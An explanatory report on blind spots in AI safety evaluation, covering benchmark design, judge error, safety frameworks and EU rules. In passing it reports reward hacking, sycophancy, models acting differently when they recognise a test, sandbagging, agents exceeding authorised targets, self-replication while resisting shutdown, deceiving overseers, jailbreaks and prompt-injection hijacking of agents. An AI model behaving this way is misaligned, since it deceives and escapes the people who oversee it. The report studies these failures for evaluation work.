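# Rare and Hard-to-Measure Failures in AI Safety Evaluation

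## What is a safety score, and which failures can it miss?

A safety evaluation tests whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system behaves unsafely, and how often. Companies run these evaluations before they release a new model, and outside bodies run them to compare products. Most of the systems tested are chatbots and agents built on large language models, which are programs that have learned from vast amounts of text to answer whatever a user types. Agents can also act, for example by running code or sending an email. Evaluators sort failures into failure classes, each a kind of unsafe behaviour or outcome, such as help with weapons or manipulation of users. Many then combine the results from several classes into a safety score, a single number or grade that a buyer or manager without technical training can use to decide whether to adopt or release the system.

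Safety scores seldom include some kinds of failure. A rare failure is so unlikely in any single use that a test of ordinary size will probably not show it. A hard-to-measure failure is one that no test or judge can reliably identify, however often it happens. Does leaving these failures out make a system look safer than it is, and if so, by how much? Should evaluators count them in the score anyway, or estimate and report them some other way?

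### One evaluation from start to finish

AILuminate is a benchmark, a standard test that evaluators can run the same way on many systems. MLCommons, a non-profit association of companies and academics, publishes it. The paper *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes how version 1.0 works.

The designers began with a list of twelve failure classes, including violent crimes, child sexual exploitation, defamation, and "specialized advice" on health, law, money and elections. A written standard for each class defines which replies are acceptable. For example, a chatbot may give information about chemical weapons but may not help anyone make one. Contractors then wrote the prompts. The official set has 12,000 prompts, 1,000 for each class, and MLCommons keeps it secret so that developers cannot tune their systems to it. Some prompts ask directly for something harmful, while others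 include a simple excuse, such as a claim to be a safety researcher.

Software sends each prompt to the system and stores its single reply. A judge, which can be a person, a program or a model, then decides whether the reply counts as a failure. People judge slowly and their verdicts are hard to repeat, so AILuminate uses a panel of language models, some of them trained on replies that human raters had already labelled. The failure rate for a class is the share of its replies judged to be failures, and the overall score is that share across all the prompts.

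The score then becomes one of five grades. "Excellent" requires a failure rate of at most 0.1%. The other grades compare the system with a reference model, the weaker of the two best-scoring small open models. If the reference fails on 2% of prompts, a system that fails on 1% earns "Very Good", and the grade doesn't show those 120 bad replies. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), several leading models have earned "Very Good" or "Good" under standard use, but every model tested did worse against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safety training.

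Some developers skip the last step and publish the classes separately. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released that September, does this with prompts based on real conversations in which existing models had not yet responded well. OpenAI warns that the resulting error rates do not represent average traffic. A reader who mistakes a failure rate in tests for the failure rate in real use can be wrong by orders of magnitude.

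### Five ways for a failure to drop out

Suppose a pharmacy chain is testing a chatbot that sometimes tells customers two drugs are safe together when the combination can kill. The testers plan to check for five classes of failure, using 200 prompts for each. They can miss this failure at five points in the evaluation.

- It is not on the list. The testers took their classes from a general-purpose benchmark: weapons, self-harm, hate, privacy and fraud. Nobody asks the bot about drug combinations.
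- It is on the list, but nobody tests it. The plan has a class for drug advice, the pharmacist who was to write the prompts never got round to it, and the testers average the four classes they have.
- They test it too few times. The bot makes the mistake once in 2,000 such questions. The chance that 200 prompts show no mistake at all is 0.9995 to the power of 200, or about 90%.
- The judge gets it wrong. The bot makes the mistake during the test, but the judge only checks for a line telling the customer to ask a pharmacist. The line is there, so the reply passes.
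- The average swallows it. The bot gives a dangerous answer to 20 of the 200 drug questions, the judge catches all 20, and the bot passes the other 800 prompts. One drug question in ten goes badly wrong, and the score comes out at 98% safe.

The pharmacy's judge is fairly realistic. AILuminate's raters mark specialised advice on whether it carries a disclaimer, and they are instructed to ignore accuracy. Ghosh and colleagues list inaccurate medical advice among the hazards that the benchmark leaves out. They also found that judge error was the largest source of uncertainty they observed. They had built the judge to let few bad replies through and accepted many false alarms as a result, so its mistakes don't necessarily make the system look safer than it is.

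Average scores can hide failures outside language models too. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model that learned to detect collapsed lungs in medical images. Many of the images showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after diagnosis, and the model used the tube as a cue. Such a model can score well on the whole collection and still miss the patients who have not yet been diagnosed.

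Coverage is the share of relevant failure classes that an evaluation tests. It is useful, but it can only show that classes were left off the evaluation's list or were listed but not tested. An evaluation with full coverage can still miss a failure because of small samples, bad judging or averaging. Leaving out a class also doesn't always make the system look safer, since the system may do well on that class.

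### Rare failures and hard-to-measure failures

"Calculator hacking" is OpenAI's name for a kind of reward hacking, which means earning reward in training without doing the task as intended. It is specific enough to be fairly easy to recognise, and an automated judge can count it with one fixed set of instructions. But it is rare. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, put its rate in real use of GPT-5.4 at about 35 per 100,000 conversations. At that rate, a test on 1,000 ordinary conversations would find no cases about seven times out of ten.

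Sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy, is common. It is hard to judge because the line between kindness and flattery depends on what is true and on what the user needed to hear. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on models tuned to sound warm. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. The benchmarks missed this effect because they measured something else, not because it was rare.

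A bad reply to a user in a mental health emergency is both rare and hard to judge. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.01% of messages, or one in 10,000, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. In a million messages, a detector that is right 99% of the time would catch 99 of the 100 real cases but also flag about 10,000 other messages, so only about one flag in a hundred would be a real case. Reviewers would then have to judge whether the model's reply was good, and clinicians who rated replies on mental health, suicide and emotional reliance agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time.

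Rare failures and hard-to-measure failures need different remedies. More tests, or tests aimed at the right situations, will reveal calculator hacking. For sycophancy, evaluators need a better definition or a better judge, because adding prompts only makes a doubtful result more precise.

### Why some failures resist measurement

The problem often starts with how a benchmark defines what it measures. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann et al., 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that only 79 tied their definitions or measures to an established framework, regulation or social standard. The others may still measure something real, but it is harder to say what. Evaluators rely on proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for what they want to know, and one proxy can be built on another. For example, a set of prompts stands in for "manipulation", and a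 count of refusals stands in for good behaviour on those prompts. The final score can therefore improve without harm falling by the same proportion.

Other harms develop slowly or are spread thinly over many people. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) gives emotional dependency and lost skills as examples. These build up over months of use, so no fixed set of prompts before release can detect them. A long trial with real users might, but few release schedules would have room for one. Even within a single conversation, OpenAI notes, signs of risk can be subtle and spread across many messages. About two-thirds of the benchmarks in the review by Yu and colleagues evaluate one prompt and one reply at a time. AILuminate uses this format, and for that reason MLCommons excludes hazards, including bias, that need longer context or repeated interaction.

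A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) collects the evidence. Researchers at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, found signs of test recognition in a model's internal activity on about 26% of problems in one coding benchmark and 16% in a test of destructive coding, compared with under 1% of real conversations. Experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an evaluation group, provide fairly direct evidence that recognition changes results. Suppressing a model's reasoning about its situation increased its covert misbehaviour, and adding reasoning about being tested reduced it.

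An average score can't reveal the gap between a model's behavior in test-like settings and in ordinary ones. Vishwarupe and colleagues prove this with two hypothetical models. The first always behaves safely in test-like settings and never in ordinary ones, while the second behaves safely half the time in both. Both models score one half on an equal mix of the two settings. An evaluator has to measure each kind of setting separately to tell the models apart, which is impossible when a task exists only as a test.

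Some tests would be dangerous to run. Bengio and colleagues point out that testing whether a model helps develop weapons may require asking it to do part of that work. The judge also needs enough expertise to tell, for example, whether a design for a nuclear device would work, and someone who knows that from classified work may not be free to write it into a public marking guide.

Sometimes the harm depends on what the user does next. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the assistant was distorting users' beliefs, values or actions. It mostly measured the potential for distortion, because a transcript seldom shows what the user did afterwards. Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate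 or severe potential for distorted beliefs, so user ratings, an obvious proxy for harm, were misleading here.

### What a system can do and what it tends to do

Evaluators distinguish capability, what a system can do, from propensity, which *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) defines informally as what it tends to do. The two need different tests. GPT-6 Astra has the capability to find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Whether it attacks something it has no permission to attack is a question of propensity. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a test that gave models difficult or impossible tasks to see whether they would go beyond the authorised target. The earlier and less capable GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and Astra did so 0% of the time. *PropensityBench*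 (2025), which tests what models would do if they had dangerous tools, likewise found that general capability and safe tendencies were largely unconnected.

One success is enough to prove a capability, even if the model knew it was being tested. Repeated failure is weaker evidence that the capability is absent, because models can underperform on purpose (sandbagging). A tendency is a rate, so the evaluator needs many trials in realistic conditions, which is difficult when the behaviour is rare or the model recognises the test. Six days after Astra's release, OpenAI expanded the caveats in its system card, adding that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. Methods for measuring tendencies are also newer. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) describes most existing indicators as mere aggregates of a bias or tendency, with no underlying model like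 those testers use to relate ability to difficulty.

### Severity and exposure

A failure rate leaves out how much harm one failure does, its severity, and how often the situation in which it could occur arises in real use, its exposure. In the simplest case the three multiply:

expected harm per use = exposure × failure rate in that situation × severity

Yu and colleagues estimate exposure for Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, using a public collection of real chats. The model failed to refuse 2.2% of harmful test prompts about self-harm and 4.9% of those about hate. Self-harm requests made up about 5 in 10,000 real queries and hateful requests about 14 in 10,000. Per 100,000 queries, the model would therefore fail to refuse an estimated 1 self-harm request and 7 hateful ones. Self-harm failures are rarer, but a single one can lead to a death, and only 36 of the 210 benchmarks they reviewed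 distinguish levels of severity.

Exposure also grows with the number of users. In the same researchers' trial benchmark on American teenagers and mental health, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each fell below the standard for a good reply 12.5% of the time in scenarios about suicide attempts. The researchers estimated the potential harm from the OpenAI model at about 14 times that from Claude, largely because they put ChatGPT's share of the teenagers at 59% and Claude's at 3%. These are rough estimates based on assumed usage, not counts of actual injuries.

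## How do benchmark designers choose which failures to test?

Most designers choose failures that somebody has already described well enough to write prompts about. The broadest evidence comes from Yu and colleagues' review of 210 safety benchmarks. They searched a preprint library and the proceedings of leading conferences for papers whose title or abstract combined "benchmark" with a term such as "safety", "fairness", "privacy" or "adversarial". They then recorded the same set of features for each benchmark, and a second author checked every entry. After about 160 benchmarks, new batches stopped revealing new patterns, but the team continued to 210 to make sure.

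The team sorted the benchmarks by whether people are aware of the risk each one tests and whether they understand it. The scheme is named after Donald Rumsfeld, the former US defence secretary who made the phrase "unknown unknowns" famous.

| Category | Meaning | Benchmarks | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known knowns | People have documented the risk and watch for it | 170 | ToxiGen measures toxic text with established prompts |
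| Known unknowns | People expect the risk but don't know what form it will take | 33 | GPTFuzz varies jailbreak prompts to find new ones that work |
| Unknown knowns | Researchers understand the risk, but safety testers overlook it | 5 | CARNOVEL tests self-driving systems on scenes unlike their training data |
| Unknown unknowns | Nobody foresaw the behaviour | 2 | LLMArena lets several models interact and looks at what emerges |

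The coding also shows that the usual format is narrow. Of the benchmarks, 166 report pass-or-fail rates as their main or only result, 186 use a fixed set of test data, and 143 use single-turn exchanges, with one prompt and one reply. Of the 36 that distinguish levels of severity, 14 give a basis for the levels, such as earlier research or an industry standard. The others rely on their authors' judgement or on labels from a language model, or give no reason. Only 72 state in full which risks they exclude, though many others do so in part.

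Yu and colleagues warn that their counts indicate trends and are not precise measurements. Some similar benchmarks received different codes. AgentDojo and InjecAgent both test whether instructions hidden in outside material, such as an email, can hijack an AI agent, yet the team coded AgentDojo as a known unknown and InjecAgent as a known known. Their list also has two entries named UnQover, with different codes. The search terms may have skewed the result too, because words like "fairness" and "privacy" find established topics more easily than they find open-ended exploration. These problems are unlikely to overturn a ratio of 170 to 2.

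The 2 is harder to interpret. One of the two entries is a 2023 study in which Ethan Perez and colleagues had language models write test questions and found behaviours they had not expected, including sycophancy. Developers now test for sycophancy routinely, but the label describes what people knew when they did the work. The count does show that very few benchmark designers look for unexpected failures. It can't show how many unknown dangers exist or how bad they are, because nobody can write a test for a danger that nobody has thought of.

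The count of 170 doesn't show that known risks get too much attention, since they may well be the most common ones. It also doesn't show how many failure classes the benchmarks cover, because dozens of benchmarks can test the same few.

### How AILuminate's list took shape

*Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) describes an early trial version of AILuminate, the MLCommons benchmark. A small group drew up the list of failure classes for this version over ten weeks. They read more than 25 existing lists of AI hazards, more than 50 test sets and more than 10 sets of community guidelines from companies' trust and safety teams, and interviewed 12 experts from civil society.

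A class qualified for the list if its harm was widely recognised as illegal or posed an especially high risk to society or to individuals. Thirteen classes qualified, but the group wrote tests for only seven. They attributed the six omissions to "feasibility constraints".

| Failure class | Trial version, 2024 | Version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, indiscriminate weapons, suicide and self-harm, hate | Tested | Tested |
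| Privacy, intellectual property, defamation, sexual content | Listed, no tests | Tested |
| Specialised advice | Listed, no tests | Tested, with a disclaimer enough to pass |
| Elections | Listed, no tests | Merged into specialised advice |
| Bias | Not listed | Left out, with a separate study under way |
| Environmental impact | Not listed | Left out as "untestable" |

Vidgen and colleagues listed classes based on importance but chose which ones to test based on practicality, so the six untested classes were not the least important ones. They had no test for election misinformation, one of their two examples of a high risk to society, or for giving out private information, their example of a high risk to individuals.

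One likely obstacle is that judging several of these classes requires facts from outside the conversation. A judge can usually recognise encouragement to violence from the words alone, but has to know whether a claim is true to recognise defamation, and whether information was already public to recognise a breach of privacy.

Version 1.0 has tests for all six classes, but a class can keep its name while covering much less than it did originally. The original concern about elections was misinformation, but the disclaimer rule for specialised advice now applies to voting too. A chatbot could therefore give the wrong polling date and still pass if it advises the user to check the date.

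To make bias testable, a working group described by Ghosh and colleagues narrowed the subject "to a more tractable level". The group studies only stereotypes about men and women that are documented in English-speaking American settings. It writes pairs of prompts that differ only in gender, such as one about a boy who does ballet and one about a girl who does, and uses software to compare how positive the two replies sound. The difference in tone is a proxy for stereotyping, which is a small part of bias. Even this test was not ready for version 1.0 of AILuminate, and MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* also lists bias among the exclusions from version 1.1.

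MLCommons still uses twelve classes. It has extended the benchmark mainly by adding languages (French and Chinese) and a separate jailbreak test that includes images. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* describes a separate workstream for agents, so a good safety grade for text is no evidence about what a system does when it can act.

### How the classes become a grade

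In the trial version, Vidgen and colleagues graded each model on every class and used the lowest grade as the overall grade. They had considered the most frequent grade and the highest, but chose the lowest to reduce the risk of overstating a model's safety. Version 1.0 instead pools the replies from all classes and grades them together.

The system in the earlier example earns "Very Good" with 120 bad replies. If all 120 concern suicide and self-harm, it fails on 12% of the prompts in that class and on none of the others, and its overall grade is still "Very Good". If the reference model fails on 2% of the suicide and self-harm prompts, the system fails six times as often. The trial version's rule would have graded it "High risk" overall.

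MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* explains that systems receive a grade for each class as well as an overall grade. A careful reader can therefore still find the problem, but a buyer who looks only at the overall grade would miss it. The difference between the rules probably mattered in the trial too. Five of the 13 models were graded "High risk" overall, but only three of them were high-risk in every class. The other two might have received a better overall grade under a more forgiving rule.

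Pooling also weights all classes of harm equally, even if no one discusses their severity. Each class has 1,000 prompts, so one bad reply about copyright lowers the score as much as one about nerve gas. Vidgen and colleagues had noted that thresholds should probably differ between classes, because some harms, such as the creation of child abuse material, are much worse than others.

Most of the grades are relative to a reference model, so they can hide a failure that all systems share. If the reference model fails on 30% of the prompts in some class, a system that also fails on 30% is graded "Good". The designers sensibly chose relative grades because there is little evidence about what failure rate would count as safe. But "Good" means about as good as a strong small open model, which may not be good enough for a hospital or a school.

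### What makes a failure convenient to test

Some failures are easier to write prompts for than others. For the trial version, experts wrote 725 sentence fragments, such as "make a bomb", and software inserted them into 32 templates. One fragment could become a request for instructions, a confession, or a plea for approval. This produced 43,090 prompts, and 63% of them were about hate, because the software could fill the same sentence with the name of one social group after another. Suicide and self-harm made up 4%. A score pooled across replies to all the prompts would have been close to a hate-speech score. For version 1.0, contractors corrected the imbalance by writing equal numbers of prompts for each class of failure.

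Vidgen and colleagues also left gaps within the classes they tested because they wanted every prompt to belong to exactly one class. Much of the real concern about chemical and biological weapons involves terrorism, but they had filed terrorism under violent crimes, so they excluded it from their weapons prompts. They also avoided specialist terms so that they could publish the prompts safely, and acknowledged that this made the prompts less effective.

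Designers also need questions whose answers are easy to judge. The trial version left out questions whose danger depends on who is asking. For example, "What games do 15 year old boys like?" could come from a parent buying a present or from a predator. It also left out longer conversations, because each reply changes what the user would say next, and the number of paths soon becomes too large to review automatically. These choices helped raters agree, and three human raters gave the same verdict on 1,127 of 1,320 replies.

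The automated judge had more trouble, even with prompts chosen to be clear-cut. The raters reviewed 660 replies that it had flagged as unsafe and 660 that it had passed. By majority vote, they found only 358 of the flagged replies unsafe, along with 88 of the passed ones. The judge passed 95% of the 560,170 replies in the full trial, so a small difference in the share of passed replies that were unsafe would greatly change the number of misses. At the sample's rates, it would have missed about 71,000 unsafe replies and caught about 15,000. The sample leaned towards models and classes with more flagged replies, so the real number of misses was probably lower.

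AILuminate's designers mostly avoided existing data, despite its low cost, because they judged that earlier test sets didn't cover everything on their list, varied in quality and format, and offered few prompts for some classes. But they did use an existing safety filter, LlamaGuard, as their first judge. For a later pilot on image generators, MLCommons took some of its 774 prompts from a public collection and covered only sexual and violent content. Records of real conversations would be a better source in many ways, but Ghosh and colleagues considered them almost impossible to use because of users' privacy and the nature of the prompts.

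Benchmark designers also need to compare systems, which usually means giving them all the same prompts. An attacker, however, can tailor prompts to a single system. In a study for MLCommons, the company PRISM Eval built a tool that adjusts its prompts to the model it is attacking. Within five rounds, the share of prompts that worked rose from 8% to 78%. Techniques that succeeded against one system were often less effective against others. An evaluator who wants to know how badly a system can fail therefore has to tailor the test to it, so the results for different systems are no longer strictly comparable.

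Researchers and buyers also need different things from a comparison. In *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025) examined 26 benchmarks and collected 57 ways a benchmark can mislead its users. They point out that a public test set helps researchers compare and improve methods, but its scores stop being informative to buyers if developers train on it. AILuminate compromises by keeping its official test set secret and offering a separate practice set.

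Designers can take their classes of failure from rules that governments and companies have already written. AIR 2024, another safety benchmark, draws its classes from 8 government regulations and 16 company policies. The most complete of three earlier benchmarks covered only 71% of AIR 2024's detailed categories, and the gaps included discrimination against protected groups. A list based on existing rules has authority and suits a company that needs to show compliance, but, as Yu and colleagues note, it omits risks that institutions haven't yet written about.

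Usage policies also tend to describe what users may not ask for, so they are a natural source for tests of forbidden requests but a poor one for tests of mistakes a system makes on its own, such as an agent deleting the wrong files. AILuminate's classes, too, concern the content of replies, and Ghosh and colleagues state that they did not develop these classes to assess the risk of actual harm.

### What a list of blind spots changes

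Yu and colleagues recommend that every benchmark come with a list of what it leaves out. Their checklist asks designers to:

- state which risks they test and how they measure each one;
- name the risks they exclude and the conditions they assume, such as English text only or no use of tools;
- acknowledge that a pass is no guarantee against untested risks;
- compare their coverage with that of earlier benchmarks.

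They rate the second item as low effort, so it is unclear why only a third of benchmarks do it properly. AIR 2024 does well on the comparison with earlier work but only partly documents its exclusions.

Such a list doesn't change the score, but it does change what a reader can conclude from it. Suppose the pharmacy chain from the previous section is about to buy a chatbot with an "Excellent" grade from AILuminate. Because the benchmark's published limitations include inaccurate medical advice, the chain can see that the grade doesn't cover deadly drug combinations and that it must test for them itself. Without the list, it might reasonably have assumed that "specialised advice" covered them.

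A public list can also show which failures the designers still plan to test, so outsiders can check whether they do. MLCommons named six classes that its trial version didn't test and promised to address them, and version 1.0 has tests for all six. This is only one case, and MLCommons might have added the tests without the list.

The list has to reach the person who makes the decision. McGregor and colleagues, several of whom also worked on AILuminate, argue that a benchmark is not reliable for a user who doesn't understand it. A paragraph near the end of a technical paper will not help a manager who sees only the word "Excellent", so a short note beside the grade would be more useful.

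Even a prominent list of omitted failures covers only the omissions that the designers know about, and it gives no estimate of how often those failures occur. The list is most useful when it gives the reason for each omission. If the designers ran out of time to test a class of failures, the next version may include it, so a buyer could wait. If they left it out because no judge can assess it reliably, the buyer needs another kind of evidence.

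## How do AI companies and regulators choose which dangers to assess?

A benchmark like AILuminate helps buyers compare products. The companies that build the most advanced models also have to decide whether a new model is too dangerous to release, or even to keep training. To guide these decisions, they write safety frameworks, which name the dangers the company will assess, set risk tiers for them, and commit the company to certain precautions when a model reaches a tier. Each tier describes a level of capability or risk, such as being able to help a novice make a known biological weapon. If a framework leaves out a danger, no test result about that danger can delay a release under the framework's rules.

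OpenAI's framework is a useful example because the company has published its reasons for changing its list of dangers to assess. Persuasion was on the list in 2023, had been removed by 2025, and has since partly returned under European rules.

### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of the document, deals only with "severe harm". OpenAI sets that bar at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It gives its closest attention to capabilities whose risks meet five criteria:

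- Plausible: there is an identifiable causal path from the AI capability to a severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests of capabilities that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: there is a plausible threat model, meaning an account of who or what would cause the harm and how, that ends in severe harm.
- Net new: nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale or cost or with that little skill, using the tools of about 2021.
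- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or it becomes inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

To count as "measurable", a danger must have tests that "measure capabilities that closely track the potential for the severe harm". The tests don't have to measure the harm itself or its probability. For biological weapons, OpenAI tests whether a model can give useful help with laboratory problems and whether it can use tools to order precursor materials online, as proxies for the help a would-be attacker might get.

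The criterion also doesn't require an existing test, since OpenAI only has to be able to construct one. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's announcement from the same day, describes the tracked areas as those with "mature evaluations", which is a stricter condition. If researchers know how to test for a danger but nobody has built the test, the danger would meet the criterion but wouldn't have mature evaluations.

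Either way, the criterion favours capabilities over tendencies. A capability test can't distinguish a model that sabotages its monitoring software in one task out of 100,000 from an equally capable model that never does. Such rare failures can be as severe as any danger on OpenAI's list but still fit the criterion poorly.

The last criterion excludes most gradual harms. If millions of people slowly lose a skill or come to depend on a chatbot, the total harm might be very large, but it isn't sudden and could in principle be reversed.

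### Tracked and Research Categories

OpenAI judged that three areas met all five criteria: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research). It calls these Tracked Categories and sets two thresholds for each. A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and "Critical" if it presents a meaningful risk of a kind of threat with no ready precedent.

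Once a danger is Tracked, OpenAI runs automated tests for it before releasing any model that the framework covers, with pass marks set in advance. Staff test a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, to find out what a determined attacker could get from it. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, which can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for slower work, such as expert attacks on the model or laboratory studies. A model at High needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at Critical also needs them during development. OpenAI has committed to halting further development of a model at Critical until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The group makes recommendations to OpenAI's leadership, which decides with oversight from a committee of the board.

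Five more areas are Research Categories. OpenAI thinks they could cause or contribute to severe harm but don't yet meet the criteria:

- long-range autonomy, or carrying out a long plan such as a cyberattack without human direction;
- sandbagging;
- autonomous replication and adaptation, or surviving, copying itself and gathering resources while resisting shutdown;
- undermining safeguards, for example by deceiving the people or models that oversee it;
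- nuclear and radiological weapons.

Here OpenAI commits to developing threat models, working on better measurements and publishing summaries "where feasible". The Safety Advisory Group reviews the findings periodically and can recommend changes. OpenAI sets no High or Critical thresholds here, so a bad result doesn't directly trigger the release rules.

If a model is already rated High or Critical in a Tracked Category, OpenAI's framework suggests responding to long-range autonomy with a report on safeguards against the model itself misbehaving. If testers find that a model can undermine safeguards, the case for releasing it has to hold despite that ability. For sandbagging, OpenAI suggests either finding a way to bring out the model's real performance or assuming a cautious upper bound. These measures are sensible, but OpenAI calls them "potential" responses, and most apply only after another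 danger has crossed its threshold.

The nuclear category shows how much the "measurable" criterion affects which dangers a company tracks. In 2023, OpenAI tracked nuclear and radiological threats together with chemical and biological ones. In 2025, it moved the nuclear and radiological threats to research. It cited physical barriers, such as access to fissile material, but also said that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. OpenAI had not concluded that a nuclear weapon would do less than severe harm. The change removed the threshold for these threats, but the company still trains its models to refuse dangerous requests about such weapons and tests those refusals.

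It is reasonable to require that a threshold be testable. A company can't apply a threshold consistently if it can't tell whether a model has crossed it, and a vague threshold makes it easier for people to interpret the evidence to fit a launch date. But OpenAI's sorting leaves the dangers that are hardest to measure without a threshold and also attaches weaker duties to them, even though difficulty of measurement is not evidence that a danger is small.

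### How persuasion left the list

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) tracked four risk categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; model autonomy; and persuasion. OpenAI reasoned that strong persuasion is normally rare because it takes people so much effort, such as a long personal conversation or a polished podcast, but that a model could produce content up to its own level of persuasiveness with almost no effort. It therefore defined the persuasion risk levels by comparison with human persuaders.

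| Level | Persuasiveness of what the model produces |
|---|---|
| Low | Similar to a low-quality article |
| Medium | Similar to typical human writing, such as an opinion piece from a reputable news source |
| High | Similar to a "country-wide change agent" |
| Critical | Enough to make almost anyone act on a belief against their natural interest |

Under the 2023 rules, OpenAI could release a model only if it scored Medium or below once safeguards were in place. A model that remained at High for persuasion could not have been released, whatever its other scores. OpenAI called its thresholds speculative and expected to refine them.

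The 2025 version drops the persuasion category without moving it to research. OpenAI gives two reasons. The framework covers only severe harms as OpenAI defines them, and persuasion does "not fit the criteria for inclusion". Many of the problems also need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its Model Spec (which sets out how its models should behave), limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse, including covert influence campaigns.

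OpenAI doesn't name the criterion that persuasion fails. Its explanation refers to the definition of severe harm, but that definition had barely changed. The 2023 version required hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or the severe harm or death of "many individuals", and the 2025 version replaced "many" with "thousands". Persuasion qualified under the older wording, when OpenAI described persuasion at the Critical level as "a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states". It is hard to see why such a weapon could no longer cause severe harm sixteen months later. The newer criteria, particularly the one about instantaneous or irremediable harm, may better explain why persuasion no longer qualifies.

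The definition also works poorly for political harm. If harm is measured only in deaths, injuries and economic losses, a manipulated election can score close to zero, because it may injure no one and has no agreed dollar value.

Another objection is that the measures that replaced the persuasion category don't set a level of persuasive ability at which OpenAI would hold back a model. Those measures are a ban on political campaigning and investigations that find some of the users who break it. In 2023 the category included tests of deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving up secrets or access). In 2025 deception appears under undermining safeguards and social engineering under long-range autonomy, but mass persuasion isn't listed under any category.

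OpenAI's position is more reasonable than its short explanation suggests. Researchers can test the lower levels of the 2023 scale fairly easily by asking people for their views, showing them either a model's essay or a newspaper's, and asking again. A test for a country-wide change agent is much harder to imagine, and nobody could ethically run a full trial of whether a model can make almost anybody act against their own interests. The effect of propaganda also depends on who sees it, how often, and what the platforms carrying it do, none of which a test of the model alone would capture. These are good reasons to doubt the top two thresholds, but they don't justify ending tests of the lower levels.

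### Four dangers that companies must assess in Europe

The European Union starts with a list of dangers that a company has to assess even if it has no good test for them. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, describes the Code as a voluntary tool that helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Independent experts wrote the Code, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. The legal obligations apply whether or not a company signs, but signatories can use the Code to show that they meet them, while other companies must show compliance some other way.

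The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) applies only to the most advanced models. It concerns "systemic risks", the AI Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable models. The experts who led the drafting expected the chapter to apply to about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the text.

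Under Measure 2.1, companies identify these risks in two ways. They search for candidates of their own among risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, taking account of past incidents and near misses. And they always include four specified risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
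- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers.

Assessing persuasion became compulsory in Europe three months after OpenAI removed it from its own list of dangers. The requirement also covers several dangers that OpenAI had classed as research, since the Code's description of loss of control includes deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in a model's goals.

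For each risk, the company writes scenarios of how the harm might happen. It gathers evidence from sources outside the model, such as incident databases and expert interviews, and runs its own evaluations. The evaluations must include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, which Yu and colleagues found in almost no published benchmarks. The company then estimates the probability and severity of the harm.

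Measure 3.4 lets the company make that estimate in words, so the lack of a number doesn't excuse it from assessing a danger. Samwald and colleagues give "probability: unlikely" combined with "impact: high" as an acceptable format, alongside ranges of percentages and euros.

Measure 4.1, on deciding whether a risk is acceptable, is stricter. The company must define measurable risk tiers based on what the model can do, and may also base them on the model's tendencies or estimates of risk. At least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. If tiers don't suit a risk, the company may use other criteria instead, but only if the risk "is not a specified systemic risk". A company might use this exemption for a risk to public mental health that it had identified itself, but not for specified risks such as manipulation or loss of control.

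The two measures are compatible because the tier describes the model, while the estimate describes harm in the world, which depends on attackers, defences and luck. A company could call a manipulation disaster "unlikely" and still measure whether its model changes people's minds more effectively than trained campaigners do. The practical difficulty is that the Code requires a measurable tier for manipulation but doesn't supply one, so each company has to choose and justify its own.

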